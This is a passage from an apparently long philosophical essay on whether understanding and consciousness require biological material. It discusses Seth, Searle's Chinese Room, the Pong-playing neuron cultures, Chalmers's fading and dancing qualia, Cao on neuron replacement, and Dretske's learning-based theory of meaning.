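4. The regulation goes all the way down to single cells. Seth cites work by Chaitanya Chintaluri and Tim Vogels (2023) suggesting that neurons sometimes fire to protect themselves from a build-up of damaging chemicals. If so, we cannot neatly separate a neuron's signalling from its efforts to stay alive.
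5. Consciousness therefore probably depends on being a living body.

Seth connects the first step to the fourth with the free energy principle, a mathematical theory developed by the neuroscientist Karl Friston. According to this theory, anything that stays alive must keep a certain quantity low, and that quantity can be interpreted as errors in predicting its sensory signals. A cell that maintains its membrane and a brain that recognises a face would then be doing the same sort of thing. Seth acknowledges that the larger claims for the principle are much debated.

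Godfrey-Smith (2025), in *Biological Naturalism Without the Primacy of Prediction*, welcomes Seth's conclusion but objects to basing it on prediction. A male funnel-web spider spends almost all his life in a den, ambushing prey. Staying there would minimize surprises, but he has to leave to mate because no female will come to him. Corals release their eggs and sperm into the sea and never find out whether the timing was good. Neither animal does this to make its sensations more predictable. I think these examples weaken the idea that one principle covers everything from cells to perception, but they don't affect the more modest claim that our feelings depend on the regulation of our bodies.

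Even that modest claim is about how consciousness works in us, so it doesn't show that nothing else could be conscious. Johannes Kleiner, in *Defining Biological Naturalism*, another commentary, points out that most of the properties on Seth's list belong only to living things so far. Engineers already use predictive processing in AI systems and build chips with continuous dynamics. If self-maintenance turns out to be useful, they may build that in too. Kleiner thinks defenders of biology must therefore either name a property and accept that a machine might soon have it, or keep switching to whatever properties machines don't yet have.

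Kleiner solves this by defining biological naturalism by what it denies. Functionalists think that some formal description of how a system is organised fits all the creatures that can feel pain, and that being able to feel pain is having this organisation. Biological naturalism is then the view that no such description exists. If so, we could never make a machine conscious by building it to the right blueprint, because there would be no right blueprint. This definition avoids the awkward choice, but it has the serious drawback that it no longer mentions biology, so a person who believed in immaterial souls could accept it. The view would also be very hard to test. *If machines cannot be conscious, how would we know?*, a further reply to Seth, calls on biological naturalists to make predictions that experiments could check.

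In *The body of knowledge* (2016), the cognitive scientist Tom Ziemke applies the argument from regulation to robots. Robotics researchers usually think of a body as the robot reply does, as a set of sensors and motors for a program. Ziemke argues that a living body does something more basic than sensing and moving. It regulates itself, and this gives the creature's interactions with the world their purpose. A robot could, for example, identify a hamburger with its camera and carry it across the room, but it would never be hungry.

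This is a good diagnosis of what ordinary robots lack, and engineers can try to supply it. Kingson Man and Antonio Damasio (2019) have proposed building robots from soft, easily damaged materials, with sensors that monitor their own condition, so that they would have something to protect. Nobody knows whether such a robot would feel anything. Seth concludes that artificial consciousness would require machines that are "in some relevant sense alive", but he leaves open what that sense is and does not insist that the machines be carbon-based.

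### Energy

In *Energy Requirements Undermine Substrate Independence and Mind-Body Functionalism* (2022), the Canadian philosopher and cognitive scientist Paul Thagard argues that both brains and computers need energy to process information, and that how a system gets and uses energy depends on its material. He concludes that information processing also depends on material, contrary to the view that a mind could run on more or less anything. He admits that this is not a strict deduction, because A can depend on B and B on C without A depending on C in any interesting way.

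Most of Thagard's evidence concerns energy use. The human brain makes up about 2% of the body's weight but uses about 20% of its energy. Thagard accepts the theory that our ancestors could sustain such large brains only because cooking had made their food easier to digest. Yet the brain runs on only about 20 watts, whereas a supercomputer can need thousands.

These figures show that many designs for a mind that would work on paper would fail in practice, but they do not show that a mind has to be biological. Thagard cites IBM's TrueNorth, a chip with a million artificial neurons that uses just 70 milliwatts, to show that hardware design matters. It does, but this chip is still made of silicon. Nor does using more energy mean understanding less. If one student burned twice as many calories as another over the same algebra problem, we would not think that she understood it half as well.

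Thagard does not claim to have shown that machines cannot have minds. The epigraph to Robert Poczobut's *Czy świadomość jest niezależna od substratu?* is a passage in which Thagard allows that some future simulations might be conscious, but finds it equally plausible that they will not be. He is not a follower of Searle either. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, he wrote in 2013 that self-driving cars had already refuted the Chinese Room argument.

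### From consciousness to understanding

Even if one of these arguments shows that only living things are conscious, a machine might still understand Chinese without being conscious. Thompson can partly avoid this problem, because he argues from needs to meaning without first showing that the bacterium is conscious, but the others cannot. Seth even says that his positive arguments apply specifically to consciousness, not to everything the brain does. He thinks of intelligence as a matter of what a system can do, and allows that a good enough simulation of intelligence might be real intelligence.

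Searle's connection principle holds that a state with original intentionality must be at least potentially conscious. A woman in a dreamless sleep still believes that Paris is the capital of France, but on Searle's view this is only because her brain is in a state that could produce the conscious thought. He holds that brain processes that could never become conscious, such as the growth of the insulation around nerve fibres, are not mental.

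His main argument for the principle is that we always think of a thing in some particular way. Someone who knows no chemistry can want water without wanting H2O, even though they are the same stuff. Anything she does to get one also gets her the other, so we can't tell from her behavior which she wants, and Searle thinks we couldn't tell from a description of her neurons either. In his view, the difference lies only in how she consciously thinks of it, or would think of it.

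I doubt that only consciousness could make the difference between wanting water and wanting H2O. Someone who wants water but doesn't think of it as H2O would look puzzled if asked at dinner to pass the H2O. Her desire for water is connected to her other beliefs and to the words she uses, and a desire for H2O would have different connections. Searle would answer that these connections are only evidence of how she thinks. But a functionalist believes that thinking of something in a particular way consists in having such connections, so Searle's argument won't persuade anyone who doesn't already agree with him.

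Terence Horgan makes the connection even closer in *Original Intentionality Is Phenomenal Intentionality* (2013). He claims that original intentionality comes from the felt character of experience, and he takes this to be the real lesson of the Chinese Room. An example from Galen Strawson illustrates the idea. Two people listen to the same French news broadcast, but only one of them knows the language, and their experiences are very different. So there seems to be an experience of understanding, and the man in the room certainly doesn't have it when he looks at the Chinese characters.

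But an experience that usually accompanies understanding may not be understanding itself, since people can feel that they understand something when they don't. Leonid Rozenblit and Frank Keil (2002) asked people how well they understood everyday devices such as zips and flush toilets, and then asked them to explain how the devices worked. After trying, people rated their understanding much lower.

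Dennett argues that Searle confuses the claim that symbol manipulation cannot produce meaning with the claim that it cannot produce *awareness* of meaning. If Dennett is right, Searle's report from inside the room supports at most the second claim. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that the original 1980 argument does not directly support Searle's later conclusions about consciousness.

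Experiments also suggest that people can take in meanings without being aware of it. When two targets appear close together in a rapid stream of items on a screen, people often fail to report the second. Steven Luck and colleagues (1996) used a word as the second target and recorded a brain response that is larger when a word does not fit its context. The response was as large as usual even when people could not say what the word was, so their brains had apparently registered its meaning.

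In 1988 Peter Halligan and John Marshall, who had criticised Searle in 1980, described the stranger case of a patient who ignored the left side of things after a brain injury. They showed her two drawings of a house, identical except that flames were coming out of the left side of one. She said the houses were the same, but when they asked which she would rather live in, she usually chose the one that wasn't on fire. Later studies of other patients gave mixed results, so her case alone doesn't support a strong conclusion.

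Searle can reasonably reply that the connection principle requires only that a state could become conscious, and the word on the screen could have. All of these people were also conscious, even if they were not aware of a particular word or fire. Experiments on people can therefore show that understanding does not have to be conscious at the time, but they can't show that something that is never conscious could understand. Still, if so much of working out a meaning happens without awareness, Searle and Horgan need to explain what awareness adds. Until they do, a proof that only living things are conscious would not establish that understanding requires biology.

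### Neurons that learned to play Pong

A dish of living neurons that can learn a task has both the material that Searle's critics left out and the learning that his rule book lacked. Brett Kagan of Cortical Labs and colleagues (2022) created one in Melbourne and taught it to play Pong, the early video game in which a player moves a paddle to hit a ball. They grew about 800,000 neurons, either from mouse embryos or from human stem cells, on a chip covered with electrodes. Some electrodes stimulated the neurons in a pattern that depended on the ball's position. Others recorded the neurons' firing, which a computer used to move the paddle up or down.

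Kagan's team could not reward the neurons with food or praise, so they relied on the free energy principle, which Friston, one of the team, thought would apply to neurons in a dish. When the paddle hit the ball, the neurons received a brief, regular burst of stimulation. When it missed, they received four seconds of random stimulation. If neurons tend to avoid unpredictable input, they should change their firing in ways that lead to fewer misses. In 20-minute sessions, the rallies became longer after the first five minutes. Cultures that received no feedback did not improve in this way. The neurons never played well, and their rallies remained short.

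The paper's title claimed that the neurons "exhibit sentience", which annoyed a number of other researchers. Fuat Balcı and colleagues (2023) objected in the same journal that the results did not justify such language. Kagan's team had defined sentience as responding to sensory input through internal processes that adapt, a definition that even a learning thermostat might meet. Seth avoids the word, partly because some people use it for mere responsiveness and others for conscious feeling.

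Later work has made the neurons' learning look more impressive, but it hasn't made them look any more capable of understanding. Moein Khajehnejad and colleagues, from the same research group, reported that the cultures improved more than several standard machine-learning programs when both had played only a few rallies. Cortical Labs now sells a computer, the CL1, that contains living neurons.

It is hard to believe that these neurons understand Pong. They received electrical pulses that could just as well have represented the price of wheat, and only the experimenters knew that there was a ball. The neurons are much like Searle inside the robot's skull in this respect, except that Searle knows English. Thompson could add that the game did not matter to them, because the laboratory kept them alive whether or not they hit the ball. A defender of the learning claim could say that they had learned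 far too little, since a child who understands what a ball is can do much more with one than keep it in play.

The experiment is compatible with the biological requirement, which is that life is necessary for understanding, not that it is sufficient. But the experiment does make it implausible that living neurons will understand whatever they learn to do. Improving at Pong may not even require neurons. In 2024, Vincent Strong and colleagues at the University of Reading connected the game to a slab of gel that changes shape when a current passes through it. Earlier stimulation leaves the gel's charged particles in a different arrangement, which acts as a crude memory. The gel's accuracy improved by up to 10% as it played, though nobody has suggested that it understood what it was doing.

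## Arguments that understanding does not need biological material

The gel that improved at Pong had no neurons, but nobody thinks it understood the game, so it can't show that understanding is possible without neurons. A better test would start with someone who certainly understands a language and remove her biological material a little at a time. Surgeons can't do this, so philosophers have used thought experiments instead.

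### Replacing neurons one at a time

The Canadian cognitive scientist Zenon Pylyshyn (1980) was one of the first to argue that understanding does not need biological material, in *The 'causal power' of machines*, a short commentary on Searle's paper. He asks you to imagine that circuit chips replace more and more of the cells in your brain. Each chip runs a program that gives the same output as the old cell for every input, so the remaining cells and the muscles of your mouth receive the same signals as before. You therefore go on talking exactly as you do now. But if meaning depends on what the brain is made of, you will "eventually stop meaning anything by it", and the sounds that other people take for words will become just noises to you.

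Pylyshyn found this outcome absurd and described it as a consequence of Searle's view. He doubted that Searle could escape it by saying which material matters. Whatever level Searle picked, from groups of cells down to protein molecules or atoms, someone could simulate what happens at that level with the "wrong" material.

The human brain has about 86 billion neurons. Replacing one of an English speaker's neurons with a chip presumably doesn't affect her understanding. On the view that Pylyshyn was attacking, she understands nothing once chips have replaced all 86 billion, so her understanding must end somewhere in between. It might end suddenly, in which case replacing one particular neuron destroys it although replacing the previous 43 billion, say, did not. Or it might fade, so that with half her neurons replaced she half understands English, while still translating it, explaining it and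 making puns in it as well as ever. If neither is believable, she still understands English when her brain is all chips.

It matters which half of the neurons is replaced first. Roughly 69 billion of our neurons are in the cerebellum, which mainly helps to coordinate movement. Doctors in China have described a 24-year-old woman who never had a cerebellum. Her speech was slurred and her walk unsteady, but she could understand what people said to her. The first 43 billion chips could therefore all go into the cerebellum without testing whether understanding needs biological neurons. A better test would replace neurons in the cerebral cortex, which has about 16 billion.

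People with semantic dementia, a disease that mainly attacks the front of the temporal lobes, gradually lose the meanings of words while still speaking fluently and grammatically. They may call a zebra a horse, and later ask what a common word means. Pylyshyn's speaker would lose these meanings too, but without showing any sign of it. This makes Pylyshyn's case look strange, but it doesn't refute Searle, because Pylyshyn's chips keep sending the right signals after diseased cells would have stopped.

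In a variant that the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes, Searle operates the replacements himself. A disease disables one neuron in a man called Otto, and surgeons install an artificial one, a "synron", beside it. When neighbouring cells stimulate the synron, a light goes on in the Chinese Room. Searle looks up what to do and works valves and switches, and a radio signal makes the synron release the chemicals the old neuron would have. Neither man knows about the other. As the disease spreads, Searle takes over the work of more and more of Otto's neurons.

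When there is only one synron, Searle's ignorance has no bearing on whether Otto understands what he hears. By the end, Searle is doing the work of Otto's whole brain, which puts him in much the same position as the man with the rule book. If Otto still understands, the operator's ignorance never showed that understanding was absent. If Otto doesn't, Searle needs to say when Otto stopped understanding and why he kept insisting that he was fine. Searle could answer, as he did about Haugeland's demon, that Otto's own neurons still have the right causal powers and just need some help. But this answer is harder to give as fewer of those neurons remain.

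### Fading and dancing experience

The argument so far looks rather like a trick that relies on small steps. The same kind of reasoning would imply that a man could lose all his hair without going bald, because plucking one hair never makes him bald. In *Absent Qualia, Fading Qualia, Dancing Qualia*, David Chalmers (1995) gave a version that does not depend on the steps being small. ("Qualia" are the felt qualities of experience, such as how red looks.) He accepts that the change could be gradual, but argues that something is wrong with the cases in the middle.

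Chalmers defends the principle of organisational invariance, according to which any two systems with the same functional organisation, described finely enough, will have exactly the same kinds of experience. A system's functional organisation consists of its parts, the states each part can be in, and the rules by which each part's next state depends on the other parts and on outside input, regardless of what the parts are made of. The description is fine enough if it determines everything the system is disposed to do. Chalmers thinks the level of neurons is probably sufficient for a brain.

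A property that depends only on organisation in this way is an organisational invariant. Being a game of chess is an organisational invariant, since two people can play with bottle tops for pawns, but being milk is not. This makes Wilensky's question about simulated storms more exact, because a simulation of something will be the real thing if the property in question is an organisational invariant. Some biological activities seem not to depend much on particular materials. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy asks whether people with artificial legs walk or only simulate walking, and most of us would say that they walk.

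A definition can make a property independent of material. Kang-Sin Choi's *A Quantitative Definition of Intelligence* (2026) requires the same computation to receive the same score in any medium. This may be a useful way to define intelligence, but it can't show whether understanding depends only on how a system is organised, and Choi leaves understanding to another paper.

Chalmers argues for his principle by supposing that it is false. Then there could be a robot with silicon chips organised exactly like his neurons but with no experience. Between him and the robot there is a series of systems, each with a few more neurons replaced by chips than the last. If experience vanished suddenly at some point in the series, replacing a single neuron, or even a few molecules inside it, could eliminate a whole field of vision. Nothing else in nature seems to work like that, so he thinks experience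 would have to fade gradually.

Chalmers calls one of the intermediate systems Joe and puts him at a basketball game. Joe exclaims about the bright red and yellow uniforms but experiences only tepid pink and murky brown. He complains about the noise but experiences only a distant rumble. Joe is wide awake and reasons as well as anybody, yet he is wrong about nearly everything he is experiencing. Chalmers admits that this is conceivable but thinks it very unlikely, because in every familiar case where experience fades, something else changes too. A man falling asleep does not describe himself as alert. Some patients with brain damage do deny that they are blind, but their reasoning, unlike Joe's, is impaired.

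The second argument is meant to show that the chips would also leave the *kind* of experience unchanged. Suppose that Chalmers sees an apple as red, while his silicon counterpart sees it as blue. If we replace his neurons with chips in ten equal steps, each covering 8.6 billion neurons for a whole human brain, at least one step must make a noticeable difference. We build a silicon copy of the neurons replaced at that step, install it beside them, and add a switch, so that the apple looks red when the neurons are connected and blue when the chips are. Flipping the switch back and forth would make the colours "dance", but he would not notice, because everything in his brain that could lead him to say or judge that something had changed would go on as before. Chalmers finds it incredible that someone paying full attention could miss such a large change.

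Schwitzgebel (2010), in *Chalmers's Fading/Dancing Qualia and Self-Knowledge*, thinks introspection might well miss a real difference in experience in such a case. This is a good objection, because the switch is designed to keep any process from detecting a change, and it would be surprising if introspection were the exception. People also miss large changes in ordinary life. Daniel Simons and Daniel Levin (1998) had a stranger ask pedestrians for directions, then swapped him for a different man while two people carried a door between him and the pedestrian. About half of the pedestrians did not notice. Chalmers can answer that they weren't attending to the stranger's face, whereas his subject is staring at the apple. But the dancing qualia argument still relies on trusting introspection in a situation unlike any in which we have been able to check it.

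Both arguments are about experience, and understanding may be something else. If Searle and Horgan are right that understanding requires consciousness, Chalmers's conclusion supports machine understanding, because a brain of chips would have the same experience of understanding as the original speaker. If understanding doesn't require consciousness, we can apply the fading case to understanding directly. Joe says he knows what a hamburger is. People often overrate their own understanding, as subjects did with flush toilets, but they discover this when they try to explain, and Joe explains hamburgers perfectly well. It is harder to say what he has lost here than in the colour case, where we could at least imagine a paler red. So the argument seems to work better for understanding than for experience, unless one is already convinced that understanding is a kind of experience.

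It also leaves learning exactly where it was. A chip that does whatever the old neuron did must copy the effects of everything the speaker has learned, since learning changes how strongly her neurons influence one another. What survives the operation is a pattern that her experience produced. (Whether the same pattern would mean anything in a brain with no past is a separate problem.)

### What Searle thought would happen

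Since Searle thought it an empirical question whether silicon could have the brain's causal powers, he could not rule out in advance that the operation would succeed. In *The Rediscovery of the Mind* (1992) he went through it himself. Your brain is deteriorating and you are going blind, so your doctors put silicon chips into your visual cortex, and then into the rest of your brain as the damage spreads. He thought that any of three things might happen:

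1. The chips work, and your mental life goes on as before.
2. Your conscious experience shrinks to nothing, but your behaviour stays the same.
3. Your mental life goes on as before, but you gradually lose the power to act, until you are completely paralysed and your doctors can't tell that anyone is there.

Searle used these cases to argue that mind can exist without behaviour, and behaviour without mind. The first outcome is consistent with his view, since he could say that silicon had turned out to have the right causal powers. Only the second directly contradicts the principle of organisational invariance. The third is irrelevant to it, as Chalmers points out, because chips that leave you paralysed have not preserved the organisation of your brain.

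In Searle's description, the doctors hold up a red object and ask what you see. You want to cry out that you are going blind, but you hear your own voice say, beyond your control, that you see a red object. Searle's patient, unlike Joe, knows what is happening to him and can't tell anyone. Chalmers replies that there is nowhere in the brain for this knowledge to be. The surviving neurons are doing exactly what they would have done if the others had not been replaced, and Searle surely doesn't believe that the chips are supporting the patient's horror. With no corresponding change in what the neurons are doing, a small shift in colour might be just about believable, but a change from "Nice basketball game" to the thought that one is trapped in a horror film is much less so.

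This reply is particularly awkward for Searle because he believes that brain processes cause mental states. He would need the same firing in the same neurons to cause enjoyment one day and terror the next, merely because chips had replaced some other cells. He could instead give up the claim that the patient is trapped and say that the patient's mind dims without the patient noticing, but then he would face the problem raised by Joe's case.

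It is also unclear how anyone could find out which outcome had occurred, since the patient says the same things in the first and second cases. Reversing the operation and asking him what it was like wouldn't help, because his restored neurons would be in the states they would have reached without it, and he would report nothing unusual. Chalmers says there is no point in performing his own switching experiment, since we already know what the subject will say, but he thinks the report would still count as evidence for his side. If the subject would say the same thing whether or not his experience had changed, the report is very weak evidence. Searle called the question empirical, but no experiment of this sort could detect the result he described.

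### Whether anything else could do a neuron's job

Everything so far assumes that a chip can do what a neuron does. Chalmers replies that if silicon can't do this, no silicon system will have the same organisation as a brain, so the principle will not have been refuted. That is correct, but as Andreas Mogensen observes in *How to Resist the Fading Qualia Argument*, the principle still allows that only systems made of neurons, glia (the brain's support cells) and the like are conscious, because the laws of nature may prevent anything else from having the required organisation. A believer in the biological requirement could then accept everything Chalmers says.

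In *Multiple realizability and the spirit of functionalism* (2022), the philosopher Rosa Cao argues that this is a serious possibility. The thought experiment treats a neuron as a device that receives and sends pulses. Real neurons also respond to hormones and to dozens of signalling chemicals, some of which reach many cells at once. One of these chemicals, the gas nitric oxide, passes straight through cell membranes. Neurons grow new connections and withdraw old ones, and the exact timing of their pulses affects which connections become stronger. Glia absorb the chemicals that neurons release and help determine how long a signal lasts. A replacement would have to do its part in all of this, and engineers who added one capacity after another might end up building a neuron.

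Functionalists can say that most of this does not matter, since a neuron also has a weight and a colour, and no one would insist on copying those. But they need some way of deciding what to leave out. If they describe the neuron's job in full detail, perhaps only a neuron can do it. A chip can do the job under a rougher description, but it is then no longer a perfect substitute, so functionalists need a new argument that understanding survives the replacement. Chalmers would also replace the glia if they turn out to play an important role, but that only adds to the list of things to copy.

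One reason to prefer the rougher description is that brains vary a lot. Two people can both understand the word "hamburger" even though no neuron in one head has an exact counterpart in the other. Astrid Prinz, Dirk Bucher and Eve Marder (2004) found something similar when they simulated more than 20 million versions of a small circuit that drives part of a lobster's stomach, varying the settings for its cells and connections. Over 400,000 versions produced a realistic rhythm, some with very different settings from others. So a nervous system can do the same job in many ways. But all of the versions were models of neurons, so Cao could accept the result and still doubt that a chip could do the same job.

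Modeling just the pulses of a single neuron is difficult. David Beniaguev, Idan Segev and Michael London (2021) trained artificial neural networks to predict, millisecond by millisecond, when one neuron from the cortex would fire. They needed networks with five to eight layers. Most of the difficulty came from NMDA receptors, which make a neuron's response to several inputs differ from the sum of its responses to each. Without those receptors, a network with a single layer between input and output was enough.

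The networks did copy their target, so this result doesn't prove that a neuron is too complicated to copy, though people sometimes cite it that way. The target was itself a detailed computer model of a rat neuron, so the result doesn't show whether a network could copy whatever that model left out. Two years later Aaron Spieler and colleagues matched the same target with fewer than 10,000 adjustable numbers instead of millions, which suggests that part of the complexity came from the choice of network. None of these models released a chemical or grew a connection, so they don't refute Cao's argument, but they make it hard to believe that a machine can't reproduce the pulses themselves.

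### Models of a fly's brain

Researchers can now model every neuron in a fruit fly's brain, though only crudely. Philip Shiu and colleagues (2024) used a map of a real fly's brain to build a model with more than 125,000 neurons and about 50 million connections. Every model neuron follows the same simple rule, adding up its inputs, gradually losing the charge it has built up, and firing when that charge passes a threshold. When the researchers switched on the model's sugar-sensing neurons, activity spread to the neurons that make a fly extend its mouthparts to eat. The model also correctly predicted the results of many experiments on living flies.

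In 2025 Felix Wang and colleagues simulated the fly's wiring, about 140,000 neurons, on 12 of Intel's Loihi 2 chips, whose circuits communicate in spikes. The simulation ran far faster than on conventional hardware. The same year, Stuart Berg and colleagues released a map of a male fly's brain and nerve cord together, with some 166,000 neurons, so modellers can now include the nerve cord. In March 2026 the company Eon Systems announced that it had connected Shiu's model to a simulated body, which walked, groomed itself and fed. The brain model controlled less than the demonstration suggested, because its output went to separate movement programs that worked out how to move each leg.

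These models leave out most of what Cao emphasises. In Shiu's model, the neurons are silent until something stimulates them, there are no hormones or slow chemical signals, and nothing learns. Wiring and a simple rule still predict a lot about feeding, which suggests that much of a neuron's chemistry is unnecessary for that task. But whether a real fly eats also depends on how hungry it is, and hunger involves the chemistry that the model omits. Nobody claims that flies understand sentences, and a human brain has about 600,000 times as many neurons as the model on the Loihi chips.

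The closest experiment in people to Pylyshyn's operation is still far from it, because it assisted living neurons and replaced none. Robert Hampson and colleagues (2018) used electrodes already in the brains of epilepsy patients to record activity in one part of the hippocampus, which helps to form memories. A computer model predicted how the next group of cells should respond, and the electrodes stimulated those cells accordingly. The patients' scores on memory tests improved by about a third, which shows that a brain can use signals calculated by a program.

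### Aliens with different brains

In the argument from aliens, visitors from another planet learn English, trade with us, make jokes and complain about the weather. We would surely say that they understood us, even before we knew what was in their heads. If their unfamiliar chemistry is no reason to doubt that they understand, the argument goes, then neither is a robot's silicon.

Steven Pinker reverses this intuition by citing a science fiction story in which aliens discover that human heads are full of meat and can't believe that meat thinks. The aliens are wrong about us, and we might be just as wrong about machines. The story is a fair warning against relying on intuitions about materials, including Searle's about stones and toilet paper. It doesn't show that any particular machine thinks, because people who are sure that it does might also be wrong.

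Searle has a reasonable reply to the main argument. He had already allowed that Martians with green slime in their heads might think, so he doesn't need to check what aliens are made of. If they talk sensibly and we don't know how they do it, understanding is the best explanation. He denied that the robot understood because he knew that a program explained its behaviour, not because it was made of silicon. He would also deny that the aliens understood if they turned out to be following a rule book.

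This reply defends Searle but not the claim that understanding requires biology. Someone who thinks that understanding depends on the chemistry of human neurons has to say that the aliens don't understand us, or at least that we should doubt it. A more cautious defender might say only that whatever understands must be alive, as the aliens presumably are. To test this, we would have to imagine visitors who were not alive, perhaps machines whose makers died out long ago. Many people would be less confident that these visitors understood us, but it isn't obvious why they should be if the conversation is just as good.

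### What evolution could select

Natural selection raises a different problem. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy presents it roughly as follows:

1. Natural selection favours creatures because of what they do.
2. According to Searle, a system could behave exactly like one that understands, in every situation, without understanding anything.
3. Selection could not favour the one that understands over the one that doesn't.
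4. It is therefore a mystery why creatures that understand ever evolved, and their understanding seems to make no difference to anything.

The third step follows from the first two, but the fourth does not. Selection can only act on differences among animals that exist. Perhaps no mutation produced creatures with all our ancestors' abilities but no understanding, so our ancestors never competed with any. Understanding might be how nervous systems produce intelligent behaviour. In that case selection could have favoured ancestors who understood over less intelligent rivals, even if a different mechanism could in principle have worked equally well.

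Understanding can be useful even if another mechanism could produce the same behaviour. Birds stay up by flapping their wings, even though jet aircraft stay up without flapping. Similarly, Searle can say that we produce intelligent behaviour by understanding, and that a computer might produce the same behaviour in another way. He could also say that understanding is a by-product of something useful, as the redness of blood is a by-product of the molecule that carries oxygen, but this would be strange because understanding seems to guide nearly everything we do.

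The first reply defeats the argument as it stands. It also somewhat weakens Searle's position, because a jet really flies even though it doesn't flap. If understanding is like flapping, it is one method among several, and a machine could get the same results without it. But if understanding is like flying, any machine that gets the same results also understands. We can't tell from evolution which comparison is right, since a bird that flaps well also flies well.

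### Dennett on speed

According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Dennett, one of Searle's fiercest critics, wrote in 1987 that programming is "precisely what could give something a mind", but also that the right sorts of programs were unlikely to run on anything except organic human brains. He argued that intelligence depends on speed. An animal that takes a week to recognise a tiger isn't intelligent, however clever its reasoning, because it can't react in time to survive. Brains are fast enough because billions of neurons work at the same time, and Dennett doubted that any other material could be as fast.

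The man in the Chinese Room is very slow by this standard. If Searle were running all of Otto's synrons, each needed attention just once a second, and he could deal with one every second, a single second of Otto's life would take him more than 2,700 years. Pinker thinks this slowness is why the room seems so obviously not to understand. Waving a magnet in the dark produces electromagnetic waves, but they oscillate much too slowly for anyone to see. Concluding from this that light can't be an electromagnetic wave would be a mistake, and Pinker thinks Searle makes the same mistake when he concludes from a slow computation that understanding can't be computation.

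Tim Maudlin, a philosopher of physics, disagrees with Dennett about whether speed is essential. The encyclopedia adds that if we met aliens who thought a thousand times faster than we do, we would not conclude that we had never understood our own languages. This seems right, since a slow reader can understand a novel as well as a fast one, although speed does matter for staying alive and for holding a conversation.

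Even if Dennett was right about speed, his claim gives the biological requirement very little support. It makes neurons necessary only until engineers build something else that is fast enough. Silicon computers now hold fluent conversations in Chinese at the speed of a human speaker, much faster than Dennett's remark would suggest. He could still have said that they were running the wrong sorts of programs, but that would be an objection to how they are organised, not to what they are made of.

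## How learning could give inner states their meaning

The speakers in the neuron-replacement cases already understand English before the operation, so these cases don't explain how anything comes to understand. The American philosopher Fred Dretske (1932–2013) thought that learning was a large part of the explanation, and his work gives the learning claim its fullest philosophical basis. On his history-based theory of content, what a state is about depends on how it came to do its job.

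Dretske nevertheless agreed with Searle about ordinary computers. In *Machines and the mental* (1985), he argued that a pocket calculator doesn't add. Someone who presses 7, plus and 5 and reads 12 from the display has added two numbers with the calculator's help, as people once did with an abacus. The numbers make no difference to the calculator, whose circuits would go through the same changes if everyone used those keys for musical notes. In *Minds, Machines and Meaning* (1986), he held that symbols are information in the true sense only if they have some relevance to whatever is manipulating them.

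Larry Hauser, who also doubted Searle's report of his own ignorance, thinks that calculators calculate and that calculating is a kind of thinking. In *Why Isn't My Pocket Calculator a Thinking Thing?*, he suggests that people may deny this because they fear where it leads. He quotes Dretske as saying that if machines can add, "the barriers between mind and machine have been breached". Ordinary usage supports Hauser, since we say that calculators add, but we also say that plants want water. Dretske's reason for denying that calculators add matters more than how we use the word. He thinks that nothing in a calculator happens because of what its symbols mean.

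*Robot Intentionality III*, a set of course notes from Texas A&M University-Corpus Christi, contrasts Dretske with most of Searle's critics, who look for some understanding in the room. Dretske accepts that the room has none and asks what one would have to add. He thought original intentionality was neither rare nor special, and that an engineer could start from parts that already have a little of it.

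### A recipe for thought

In his 1994 essay *If You Can't Make One, You Don't Know How It Works*, Dretske compares explaining the mind to writing a recipe. Just as a recipe for cake can't list cake as an ingredient, a recipe for thought can't include a person who interprets the machine's states, because interpreting is already thinking.

His first ingredient was a compass. The needle points towards magnetic north whether or not anyone looks at it, so it doesn't need an interpreter. It is also selective in roughly the way beliefs are. Polar bears live in the far north, but the needle doesn't indicate where they are, because it would point the same way if they all moved south. Similarly, a person can desire water without desiring H2O.

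But a compass can't make a mistake. If someone holds a magnet beside it, the needle swings round, but it still shows the direction of the magnetic field at that spot. It is wrong only by the standard of a hiker who wants to find north. A belief can be false even if nobody else has any use for it, so the recipe needed a second ingredient.

Dretske found it in the idea of a function, or job. A car's fuel gauge is wrong if it reads full when the tank is empty, because its job is to show how much fuel there is. The car's designers gave it that job, however, which makes its meaning derived, like that of a shopping list. Dretske had to explain how a state could get a job that nobody assigned to it. In *Explaining Behavior* (1988) he argued that learning can do this:

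1. A state inside an animal indicates some condition in the world, as a needle indicates north.
2. A certain movement benefits the animal when that condition holds.
3. Learning makes the inner state a cause of the movement, because the state indicates the condition.
4. The state then has the job of indicating the condition. If it occurs when the condition doesn't hold, it misrepresents the world.

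### A rat, a flap and some food

Suppose a rat is repeatedly put in a box with a flap that has food behind it half the time. (The numbers in this example are invented.) A pattern of firing in the rat's brain, C, is active 95% of the time when food is present and 5% of the time when it is not. At first C does not affect whether the rat pushes the flap, which it does one time in five whether or not C is active.

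A push is much more likely to yield food when C is active. Out of 200 trials, food is present in 95 of the 100 where C is active and in only 5 of the 100 where it is inactive.

The rat could then learn by a simple rule. Whenever it pushes while C is active and gets food, the chance that it will push the next time C is active moves a tenth of the way towards 100%. If it pushes and gets no food, the chance moves a tenth of the way towards zero. One reward takes the chance from 20% to 28%, another takes it to about 35%, and 19 in a row would take it to 89%. In the long run it would hover around 95%. By the same rule, the chance of a push when C is inactive would fall to about 5%.

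C now causes the rat to push because C indicated food while the rat was learning. If food had been equally likely with and without C, pushing would have been rewarded equally often either way, so C would have made no difference to the rat's behaviour.

A week later, someone wipes an empty flap with a cloth that smells of the food. C becomes active, and the rat pushes the flap but finds no food. On Dretske's theory this is an error, because C now has the function of indicating food. C was sometimes active without food before the training too, but that was not an error because C did not yet have this function.

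Dretske distinguishes two causes of the push. The triggering cause, the smell, explains why the push happened just then. The structuring cause explains why C led to a push and not to something else, such as a sneeze. A thermostat has both kinds of cause. A drop in temperature triggers it, but it turns on the heating instead of the washing machine because an electrician wired it that way. In the rat, which nobody wired, C leads to a push because of what C indicated, so C's meaning helps explain what the rat does.

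### The same behaviour from an engineer

An engineer could build a robot rat with a smell sensor and set it to push the flap 95% of the time when the sensor is active and 5% of the time when it is not. The robot would behave just like the trained rat, and it would also push when someone wipes the flap with the cloth. Dretske would say that its sensor has only a derived job, like the fuel gauge's, because the engineer connected it to the motor for her own purposes.

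One could object that she connected it because it indicates food. Dretske can answer that she connected it because she *believed* that it indicates food. She would have wired the robot the same way even if she had been wrong, whereas the rat would not have learned to rely on a smell that had nothing to do with food. It's not clear that this difference matters so much. A child whose parents tell her that a certain mushroom is poisonous also depends on what someone else believes, and would have come to avoid it even if they were wrong. Nobody thinks this makes her belief merely derived. Dretske would have to add that the child, unlike the robot, can already understand what she is told.

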